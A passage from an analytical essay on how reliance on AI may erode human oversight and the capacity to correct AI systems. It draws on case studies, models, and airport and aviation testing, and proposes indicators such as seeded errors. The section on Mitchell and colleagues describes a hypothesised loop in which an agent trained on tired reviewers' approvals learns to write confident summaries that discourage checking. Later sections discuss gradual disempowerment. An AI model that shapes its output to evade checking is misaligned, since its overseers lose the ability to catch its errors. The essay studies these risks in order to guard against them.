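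Green would make the agency justify the algorithm before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review. In the example, a trial would have exposed the overestimate. Sterz and colleagues resist abandoning human oversight. They note that results are mixed, that some overseers find errors, and that research has found that some kinds of training and design can help, though not consistently.

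The hotline supports their caution. But if reliance erodes skill, Green's remedy needs to go further. A trial before adoption tests officers who learned their work without the recommender. Even accurate results could be badly out of date five years later, so the agency would need to repeat the trial for as long as it relied on those officers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often entire years' worth. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

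Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document a few hundred euros of their own contribution might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Politicians had also demanded tougher action against fraud after a benefits scandal in 2013.

The Dutch tax administration used an algorithm to score applications for childcare benefits for risk and help choose which applicants to check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration had unlawfully used applicants' nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no information about why the system had flagged them.

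In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised that it had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. Like most of the record, this suggests that people had not lost the ability to correct the machine.

The affair is good evidence that a human reviewer is not enough to prevent harm, but it is poor evidence of deskilling. More skilled caseworkers could have prevented only some of the harm, because they would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule. A proportionate rule would have spared many parents ruinous debts, even with the same caseworkers and algorithm. Reviewers might have challenged the selection if they had known that nationality raised an applicant's score, but they lacked that information from the start. There is no sign that they were once able to challenge it and lost this ability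 through reliance.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the strongest version of the claim that reliance erodes oversight. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument runs roughly as follows:

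1. The user of an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces more plans and actions than anyone can read.
2. Frequent requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.
3. Users practice the underlying work less, and so lose the knowledge they would need to judge it.
4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, which rewards whatever tired users let through.

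The last step would be especially harmful. Suppose alert reviewers approve 95% of an agent's sound actions and 40% of its faulty ones, while tired reviewers approve 99% and 90%. The gap falls from 55 percentage points to 9, so approval becomes much weaker evidence that an action was right. An agent trained on these approvals might learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't document a case of it.

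Their paper argues for a position and reports no experiment of its own. Some of the research it cites is only loosely connected to its main claim. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from overseeing an agent. Other evidence comes from developers who said they felt bored and distant from their code. A more relevant study found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study describes how these developers check an agent's work but doesn't establish that they used to check better.

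The slogan also fails to distinguish fatigue from lost skill, although a tired officer may recover by the next morning. Evidence of fatigue is therefore not evidence of lost skill, and the colonoscopy studies are inconclusive about lost skill. A direct test would have to measure how well people catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervising it, and compare them with a similar group who did the work themselves.

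Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a reason to doubt that adaptation will be easy, but it doesn't show that oversight will get worse. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can mislead, and that using them takes the same critical thinking that reliance may weaken.

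Not all remedies for weak oversight depend on the overseer's judgment staying good. An organization can assign reviewers who don't benefit from the actions they review, rotate staff, and audit old decisions. It can also let users review finished work as a whole instead of approving every small step. If these measures work, they limit the damage from a decline in individual judgment.

The law may do little to ensure human oversight of AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, so Article 14 may not cover them. The paper also considers the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

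### What experienced users of agents do

Data from Anthropic give some reason to doubt that users gradually stop paying attention to AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

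Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, though the first pair alone could suggest that experience makes people careless. The switch would be a sensible response to approval fatigue. It resembles the move from approval to veto that Baum and Laux describe, which doesn't always weaken protection.

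However, experienced users may interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to add an instruction, not because they caught an error. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Users who were uncomfortable with the product may have left before they became experienced. The figures also don't measure whether experienced users have become better or worse at judging code. They do show that approvals can fall while other forms of intervention rise, so approval alone is a poor measure of oversight.

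### Oversight that thins in planned stages

In many organizations, oversight declines without anyone deciding to reduce it, as officers sign off more quickly each year while the official procedure stays the same. Utah is reducing it deliberately in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, which lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

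| Patients | What a physician does | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | A wrong prescription reaching the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterward | Further harm to that patient, and repeated errors |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Repeated errors, if the sample reveals them |

The plan makes clear how much protection is left at each stage, and physicians don't have to stay vigilant through thousands of nearly identical cases. The limited list of treatments also reduces the harm an undetected mistake could do.

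The early stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. If the AI makes a certain mistake with 1% of patients, there is a 37% chance that it affects none of the first 100, but a less than 1% chance that it affects none of the first 500. The second stage is therefore much more likely to reveal the mistake, provided that the physicians recognize it.

In the final stage, whether a mistake is detected depends on the sample size and the reviewer's skill. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. A mistake that affects 1% of patients would appear in about 18% of weekly samples, so a physician who always recognized it would take between five and six weeks on average to find it. One who recognized it half the time would take more than ten weeks. Physicians who still treat acne patients elsewhere should keep the skill to recognize mistakes, but that would be harder if AI systems eventually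 handled most of those patients.

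## Whether the loss matters when the AI decides better than people

If AI systems come to treat most acne patients, and treat them better than physicians do, it may not matter that physicians can no longer check the systems' work. Organizations often give up skills when machines can do the work better. A bank whose clerks can't calculate a day's interest by hand has lost a skill, but its customers are better off if the computer makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did.

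### The case for letting the skill go

The calculator is the usual precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

AI now also outperforms professionals at work that takes much more judgment than arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint in which Nori and colleagues tested a Microsoft diagnostic system on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system was right 80% to 85.5% of the time, while 21 generalist physicians averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, and the physicians couldn't use search engines or consult colleagues, so the comparison probably exaggerates the system's lead over ordinary medical practice.

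Human review could make such a system less accurate. A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed would cut accuracy on those cases from at least 80% to about 20%. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people and AI together made worse decisions, on average, than the better of the two alone. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of these experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models.

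On this view, an organization that keeps its staff in practice is paying for a skill it would do better not to use, and other AI systems could do any checking still needed.

The calculator is an imperfect precedent, however. The studies took place in classrooms, where the aim was to teach the skill, while employers mainly want the work done. Margondai and colleagues point out that people using a calculator still do the reasoning themselves, whereas generative AI can do that too. They leave open whether this will change the outcome. The medical results are more relevant to the objection, but they measure how often the system is right and not how quickly anyone would notice if it started to go wrong.

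### What slow correction costs

Suppose the lending agency's officers would make 1,000 errors a year if they decided all 10,000 applications themselves, while the AI makes 500. Each year there is a 5% chance that the world changes in a way that misleads the AI. For example, traders might start taking payments through an app whose records the model doesn't count as income. The AI then makes errors at a rate of 4,000 a year until somebody corrects it. Officers working alone would notice the app and still make 1,000 errors a year.

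If correction takes $T$ years, the AI's expected number of errors per year is roughly

$$500 + 0.05 \times 3{,}500 \times T.$$

The agency can expect about 15 additional errors a year if it corrects the AI within a month, compared with about 263 if correction takes 18 months. Delegating to the AI is better than relying on people in both cases. But being able to correct it within a month rather than after 18 prevents about 248 errors a year, half as many as the agency prevented by adopting the AI.

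| Assumptions | People alone | AI, corrected within a month | AI, corrected after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 515 | 763 |
| The yearly chance of a change is 1% | 1,000 | 503 | 553 |
| The yearly chance of a change is 10% | 1,000 | 529 | 1,025 |
| People alone make only 700 errors | 700 | 515 | 763 |

In the last two rows, delegation is better only if the agency can correct the AI quickly. With the original assumptions, people would do better only if correction took longer than about two years and ten months.

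The conclusion also depends on counting all errors as equally bad. An AI that misreads app payments will refuse the same traders repeatedly, and some may lose their businesses. If each error during such a failure did twice the usual harm, an AI that was corrected slowly would do as much harm as 1,063 ordinary errors, slightly more than people deciding alone. But officers might also misjudge app payments at first, which would favor the AI.

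Keeping officers in practice also causes errors. If they decided 1,000 of the files unaided and got 10% of them wrong instead of 5%, the agency would make 50 extra errors a year. That is worthwhile if the practice prevents 248. If the yearly chance of a change were only 1%, practice would prevent only about 50 errors, and the agency would gain nothing. This comparison assumes that practice shortens correction from 18 months to one, which nobody has measured.

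Even when practice is worthwhile, an organization may find it hard to justify. The 50 extra errors occur every year, whereas the benefit comes roughly once in 20 years, when quick correction prevents nearly 5,000 errors. A manager who stays for three years has an 86% chance of seeing the extra errors but not the benefit.

### Why an employer may knowingly accept the loss

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model an employer who knows that AI will erode a worker's skill and chooses how much of it to use. The worker's output is

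$$p = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the intensity of AI use and $S$ is the worker's skill. The first term is what the worker still produces unaided. AI adds to output through two channels. The gain $\alpha$ is the same whoever uses the AI, while $\beta S$ depends on the user's judgment. Drafting reports from a template has a high $\alpha$ and a low $\beta$, because a senior partner gets little more from the AI than a new associate does. Client strategy is the reverse, since the AI is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. The last parameter, $\gamma$, reduces the gain as use increases, because people delegate the easiest tasks first.

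In the simplest case $\beta$ is 1, so the net benefit of AI doesn't depend on skill. The employer's best level of use is then

$$u^* = \frac{1}{2\gamma}\left(\alpha - \frac{\kappa \bar{S}}{\delta + \kappa}\right).$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the worker's potential, $\kappa$ is the speed of learning and forgetting, and $\delta$ is the rate at which the employer discounts the future. The subtracted fraction is the value of the skill the worker would lose through AI use. A less patient employer has a higher $\delta$, so it gives that skill less weight and uses more AI.

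The table applies these formulas with $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\bar{S}$ all set to 1 and $\kappa$ to 0.3 a year. Output and the value to the worker are both 100 without AI. The last column discounts all future output at 10% a year, as a worker planning a long career might.

| Who chooses | AI use | Output at first | Output in the long run | Value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient employer ($\delta$ = 10%) | 12.5% | 111 | 98 | 101.6 |
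| Manager with a three-year horizon ($\delta$ = 33%) | 26% | 119 | 93 | 99.7 |

The patient employer adopts AI even though output will eventually be lower than before. Output stays above 100 for about seven years, and those early gains outweigh the small permanent loss. Telling this employer about skill loss would not change the decision, because the calculation already includes it.

The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off than if the organization had never adopted AI, which Caosun and Aral call an augmentation trap. Output falls below 100 after about four and a half years, by which time the manager has probably left. In the model, workers who choose how much to use AI never fall into the trap, because they can always choose not to use it. The trap can also arise with a patient employer if workers value their skill for reasons the employer ignores, such as being able to change jobs.

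The objection that the loss doesn't matter when the AI is better than people can also hold in this model. If the AI working alone produces more than a fully skilled worker, complete automation raises output permanently, even though the worker's skill falls to zero. But the AI in this model never fails and the world never changes, so the model leaves out the main reason for keeping the capacity to correct the AI. It also assumes that using AI always reduces learning, which the experiments with lung-cancer scans contradict.

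Officers would regain their skill slowly if the agency waited until it needed that skill to start rebuilding it. With $\kappa$ at 0.3, officers who stopped using AI would take about 2.3 years to regain half of what they had lost.

In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model an AI that sometimes fails and find that making it better at what it does well can lower total productivity. Suppose it fails on one file in ten. An upgrade raises the quality of decisions on the other nine from 90 to 92, but officers respond by checking less, and quality on the failed file drops from 70 to 40. Average quality then falls from 88 to 86.8. In the model, whether productivity falls depends on how quickly additional effort or assistance stops improving the result.

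### How better advice could reduce shared knowledge

Lost skill can also affect people outside the organization. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, this happens because accurate advice weakens the effort that builds shared knowledge.

Suppose a lending decision succeeds only if the officer understands both how market traders' businesses work in general and the particular trader's situation. Without AI, officers get the general part right 90% of the time and the particular part 80%, so 72% of decisions succeed. Moderately accurate AI raises the particular part to 90%. Officers then put in less effort, which lowers the general part to 88%, but success still rises to 79%. Very accurate AI raises the particular part to 98%, but officers now learn so little about traders that the general part falls to 70%, and success drops to 69%, lower than without AI.

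More accurate advice eventually does harm in the model, because improving good advice further adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage as that knowledge becomes scarcer. The world also keeps changing, so general knowledge becomes outdated unless people renew it.

How bad this gets depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%, sufficiently accurate AI makes general knowledge collapse to zero. If people respond less strongly, knowledge declines without collapsing, but welfare can still fall. Acemoglu and colleagues propose deliberately making advice less precise. They also find that more effective pooling of what people learn always helps. A lending agency would find that remedy far easier to defend than giving its officers worse advice.

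Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured this response to incentives, although the collapse depends on it. They expect it to vary widely, because licenses, reputations and legal liability give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning. Their best evidence of declining effort, which is still ambiguous, is the drop in activity on question-and-answer sites mentioned earlier. Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared.

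Another criticism is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. In the model, this prevents a complete collapse, but it prevents a decline only if AI can fully replace what people contribute. Full replacement seems more likely in fields such as mathematics, where computers can check results, than in lending to market traders.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model includes the loss of existing kinds of knowledge but leaves out new kinds, such as skill in directing AI. They note that people have predicted mental decline since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. This history is a reason to be cautious about the prediction, but as they acknowledge, writing didn't draw readers' conclusions for them. Finally, they doubt that governments could enforce limits on AI accuracy, since no developer wants to sell a worse product.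 That would make the remedy impractical, but it wouldn't be evidence against the problem. A better test of the theory is whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped adding knowledge, as the theory predicts.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the assumption that everyone learns for the same reason. Real communities include experienced people whose main work is to preserve and pass on knowledge, and who would continue even if AI answered every novice's questions. Adding such people to the model removes the collapse to zero. The lending agency could apply this by paying three senior officers to study unusual cases and update its guidance. But when those officers retire, their successors will need to have learned the work.

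People may also avoid the harm by noticing when AI advice has failed and working out the answer themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes research in which this ability removes the paradox that easy copying leaves nobody better off. But reliance on AI might erode much the same ability.

### What AI checkers can replace

The agency might not need skilled officers to correct errors quickly if other AI systems could check the recommender. In the payment app example, a monitoring program could detect a sudden fall in traders' recorded income. Another system could trace it to the missing payments and prepare a new model. If they did this within a month, they would prevent most of the 248 errors without any officer practicing on live files.

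AI checking is most reliable where there is a clear test for a right answer. A program can confirm that a payslip adds up or that a mathematical proof follows the rules. It is harder to check whether a refused trader would have repaid, and a checker trained on the agency's files has the same gap in its evidence as the recommender.

More checkers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each AI checker catches 90% of the recommender's 500 errors and their failures are independent, two checkers leave five errors. But if the checkers all miss 200 of the errors because they share the cause, such as training data that treats uneven income as distress, at least those 200 remain.

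| Who checks | Errors left if failures are independent | Errors left if 200 have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One AI checker | 50 | 230 |
| Two AI checkers | 5 | 203 |
| Two AI checkers and an officer who catches 40% of errors of every kind | 3 | 122 |

The officer adds almost nothing when failures are independent, but when they share a cause, the officer catches about 81 errors that no number of similar AI checkers would find, despite being much less accurate than any of them. The table leaves out false alarms, which would reduce the benefit of every checker. The officer is useful because of independence rather than being human, so a different AI with its own source of evidence could do the same job, and an officer who had learned lending from the recommender might share its blind spot.

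Using one AI system everywhere makes shared failures more likely, as the earlier example of five lenders with the same model suggests. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related theoretical result. When AI systems learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them, replacing several specialized systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. This result is about learning, so it doesn't show how often real AI checkers fail together.

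Some errors concern what the organization should want, and better prediction alone can't correct them. Suppose one recommender would approve 300 applicants who default and refuse 200 who would have repaid, while another would approve 450 who default and refuse 100 who would have repaid. The first makes fewer errors, 500 against 550. But if the agency exists to help people whom banks turn away, it might consider a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a default. With that weighting, the second recommender does better, with an error total of 750 against 900.

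An AI could estimate these numbers, explain the choice and even predict what the agency's board would decide after careful thought. It might do this better than any officer. The board would still have to decide whether to accept the prediction, because it is responsible to the public for the agency's purpose. To decide, board members need to understand something of what refusal does to a trader, but they don't need to know how to assess a bank statement. An organization could therefore give up much of its technical skill, but it would still need people who can judge its aims.

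### From one organization to a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
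2. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
3. Companies and governments that resist the change fall behind those that don't.
4. The loss spreads, for example when companies that have grown rich through AI use their money to influence governments.
5. People could eventually become unable to affect important outcomes or even to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that society as a whole could move away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They also warn that AI decisions could become too complex for people to review without relying on more AI.

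The lending example shows how competition could have this effect. Suppose two private lenders use the same AI, but only one pays to keep its officers in practice. If the chance of a change is 5% each year, there is a 60% chance of no change for ten years. Over that decade, the lender that stopped practicing would have lower costs and make fewer errors. It could take most of the other's customers before a change showed the value of the practice.

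Losing control in this way might be good for people. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that AI systems that really shared human interests could make much better decisions than selfish or incompetent people, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. It also raises the possibility that people could respond to problems as they emerge. Both points are stronger if people can take control back when a handover goes badly.

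AI systems that each serve their own users well might still fail to protect people as a group. In an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's authors gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace or find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author is unsure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter at once.

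In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who see their influence shrinking may organize, strike or demand new laws. Such resistance could stop or reverse the process, although Jedlička also expects it could cause serious conflict. The objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but resistance might still fail or come too late.

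Studies of single organizations give this long-run argument only limited support. They show that people can stop checking a system and that some lose the skill to check it, which would make it harder for a society to notice a mistake. They don't show that people lose power. A lending agency with no skilled officers can still cancel its contract with the AI's vendor, and its board can still change the agency's aims.

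They also do not show that the loss is permanent, which the argument requires. AccComp's accountants rebuilt their skills with help from clients and a tax agency that noticed the errors, and from consultants who could trace them. Recovery would be harder if the clients, the tax agency and the consultants all depended on the same AI, but no study of a single company can show how much harder.

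## Indicators that the capacity to correct is eroding

AccComp only found out that its accountants had lost their skills when clients and the tax agency complained. An organization that wants an earlier warning has to measure its capacity to correct while the recommender is still working well. The override rate, the share of recommendations that human reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it can stay the same while the capacity collapses.

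### Why the override rate misleads

The table compares the lending agency's skilled officers, who make 490 overrides a year, with less skilled officers who override just as often.

| | Skilled officers | Less skilled officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations they reject, of 500 | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) |
| Sound recommendations they reject, of 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 390 (4.1%) |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
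| Wrong decisions that remain | 390 | 790 |

The less skilled officers leave the agency worse off than if nobody had reviewed anything.

The override rate can also fall because the model has improved. If a better model halves the errors to 250, the skilled officers will override about 3.5% of the time without becoming less careful. A manager who responded by setting a minimum override rate would do harm, because officers who had already caught the errors they could would have to reject additional sound recommendations to meet it.

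Psychologists who study how people pick out a signal from noise use a measure that accounts for both kinds of mistake:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch, $F$ is the share of sound ones they reject, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Officers who reject at random score 0. The skilled officers score 2.3 and the less skilled ones 0.9. An officer who catches 90% of errors but also rejects half of the sound recommendations scores only 1.3, so officers can't get a high score just by rejecting many recommendations.

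The agency can't calculate this from its ordinary records because it doesn't record which refusals were wrong. But it could estimate $H$ by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases, and then use the override rate to work out $F$. If officers catch 20% of the seeded errors, they probably catch about 100 of the 500 real ones. The other 390 of their 490 overrides would have overturned sound recommendations, which makes $F$ 4.1%. This works only if the agency knows roughly how often the recommender is wrong and officers treat seeded errors like real ones.

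Some overrides also produce evidence by themselves. When an officer approves someone the recommender would have refused, the agency eventually learns whether that person repaid. If repayment on these loans worsens each year while repayment on other loans doesn't, the officers' judgment may be declining. The agency gets no such evidence when an officer refuses someone the recommender would have approved, because there is no loan to repay.

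### Indicators for each part of the capacity

The table lists proposed indicators for noticing an error, diagnosing it, finding an alternative and acting. Researchers have checked only one of these indicators, seeded errors, against performance on the real task, and only at airports.

| Indicator | How to collect it | Worrying trend | What else could cause it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught (noticing) | Place known mistakes among real files | Officers catch fewer | Harder seeded errors, heavier workload | Validated in airport screening |
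| Unaided test results (noticing, diagnosing) | Have officers decide test files with the recommender off | More wrong decisions, especially by recruits | Harder files, officers who don't try | In use in aviation and research, but nobody has shown that they predict how many AI errors people catch |
| Effective number of alternatives considered (finding an alternative) | Ask officers which options they compared | The number falls though applicants are as varied as before | More similar cases, new categories | Proposal |
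| Share of decisions randomized or made independently (diagnosing, finding an alternative) | Count them in the decision log | The share falls toward zero | A trial that has answered its question | Proposal |
| Time from an error's start to its discovery (noticing) | Rerun old files to date the start | The time grows, or outsiders find more of the errors | Subtler errors, outcomes that arrive later | Proposal |
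| Time needed to work without the system (acting) | Switch it off at one branch and time the return to normal service | Recovery takes longer each year | More applications, fewer staff | Proposal, with a precedent in bank regulation |
| Number of staff able to rebuild or replace it (finding an alternative, acting) | Count those who have done it in an exercise | The number falls to one or zero | A planned move to an outside supplier | Proposal |

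The average time to discover a fault can fall because officers have stopped finding the harder ones. Suppose ten faults arise, and officers find six after one month and four after 18 months, an average of 7.8 months. If officers later become unable to find the four harder faults, the average for the faults they do find falls to one month. The agency should therefore also have someone search old decisions for faults that nobody reported.

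Serious faults may also be too rare to reveal a trend. If changes in the world cause the recommender to fail only once in 20 years, the agency can't wait for several examples. It could instead build a fault into a copy of the recommender, give a team the copy's output and time how long they take to explain what is wrong.

The effective number of alternatives, which counts similar options as less than fully separate, tends to come out too low in small samples. If officers' proposals really fall evenly into five kinds, a sample of 20 will give about 4.5 on average, and a sample of 200 will give nearly 5. An agency that compared a large sample from one year with a small sample from the next could see a decline that hadn't happened.

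The agency should record the number of independent decisions as well as their share. Five percent of all applications is 500 cases, but 5% of one rare type may be only ten. It should also track how often officers who work independently agree with the model's recommendations. If agreement rises from 80% to 95% and neither the model nor the mix of cases has changed, the officers' own judgment may have shifted toward the model's, which would make their decisions less useful as a check.

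A drill without the system has to measure accuracy as well as speed. The agency receives about 40 applications per working day. Officers who can assess only 30 a day unaided will have a backlog of 200 after four weeks. They could avoid the backlog by approving almost everyone, so the drill should end only when officers are keeping up and making acceptable decisions.

The agency should count staff as able to replace the recommender only if they have shown that they can, for example by building a working substitute from archived files. At AccComp, much of the knowledge depended on one accountant, who left. If each such person independently has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing all of them that year is 10% for an agency with one and 1% for an agency with two.

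Catrinescu predicts that firms that lose senior staff to resignation will lose the ability to train successors faster than firms that choose who leaves, because the people who resign tend to be the most marketable. Nobody has tested this yet.

### Using two indicators to find the cause

Comparing officers' results on seeded errors and unaided tests can help the agency choose a remedy. If officers catch fewer seeded errors but do as well as before in unaided tests, they may need more time per file, and retraining would achieve little.

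If both results fall, the agency should compare recruits with long-serving staff to see who needs training. If only the unaided results fall, the agency may have lost a skill that oversight doesn't need. It might accept the loss, provided it has another way to keep working if the recommender fails.

Both results could also hold steady while faults take longer to discover, which would suggest a problem above the level of the individual officer. Perhaps nobody compares files to look for patterns, or officers report problems to someone who can't change the model.

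### How many cases a test needs

Small tests can easily mislead. If officers catch a share $p$ of $n$ seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 50 seeded errors and a 60% catch rate, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%.

Comparing two periods takes more cases, because both results are uncertain. The table shows how many seeded errors the agency needs in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

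| Fall in the catch rate | Seeded errors needed per period |
|---|---|
| From 60% to 30% | About 40 |
| From 60% to 40% | About 100 |
| From 60% to 50% | About 390 |

With only 50 seeded errors per period, the agency would miss a fall from 60% to 40% about half the time. It should also spread the errors across many officers. If five people received all 100, the result might mostly reflect how good those five are.

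Unaided tests can need even more files. Detecting a rise in officers' error rate from 10% to 15% takes about 690 files per period. The agency could use fewer if it chose difficult files, on which officers make more mistakes, and kept the difficulty the same from year to year.

### False threats in airport screening

Airports have long used seeded errors to test baggage screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether the threat was a projection.

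In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability here is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance.

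About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projections in the first half-year of the data and 324 in the last.

More projections became necessary because the average score rose until most screeners were close to the maximum and their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognize the stock images. They advise airports to replace more of the easy images when average scores approach 90%.

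If officers at the lending agency gradually learn to recognize seeded errors, their scores could rise while their ability to catch real errors falls. This is a particular danger for an organization that uses those scores to detect a decline.

The best evidence that the method works comes from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. The scores therefore help identify who is better at catching real threats, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of them. Earlier evidence was weaker, with Mitroff and colleagues, cited by Buser and colleagues, finding a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

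These tests can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when the threat was in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Loan officers tested with forged payslips in the wrong font could likewise learn to look for the font.

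The lending agency could use this method to track its officers as a group, but not individually. Screeners in the study saw an average of 345 projections each in half a year. Projections appeared in 2.9% of images, so each screener viewed about 12,000 images in that time. If the agency has 40 officers, each handles 250 files a year. At the airport's 2.9% rate, an officer would see about seven seeded errors a year and take nearly 14 years to reach 100.

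### Manual flying

Pilots also have to take over from a system that usually works. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, treats the loss of manual flying skill as a safety risk. It recommends that airlines regularly assess pilots' ability to fly by hand and encourage them to do so in suitable conditions, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival.

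The guidance also warns that many exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests unexpected ones, such as flying an approach by hand from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or the usual guidance on the display. Accident and incident reports link errors in manual flying during unusual events to weak cognitive skills, which a well-rehearsed maneuver may not test. Similarly, a loan officer could do well on a yearly test of standard cases and still fail to understand a new kind of income.

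The FAA advises airlines against fixed practice quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. An organization that requires its staff to decide 200 files a year without AI recommendations should therefore treat that figure as a guess and adjust it based on test results.

European regulators are more cautious about practice on real flights. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, in normal service, but advises airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. Some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends using flight data to check whether manual flying leads to more or larger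 deviations from normal precision, which would show the drawbacks of practice as well as its benefits.

Neither regulator cites a measured effect of manual practice on accident rates. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study, suggests which skills to test. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly, eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automated systems work seemed especially likely to fade, as did skill in collecting and combining information and in making estimates. Planning, prediction and communication held up better.

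The study had eight pilots per group, so it could miss all but large differences. It also tested pilots who had stopped flying, not pilots who flew every week on autopilot. Lubold and colleagues found that time away didn't fully explain the decline, so an organization shouldn't rely on the date of someone's last unaided decision instead of testing them.

### Exit plans in finance

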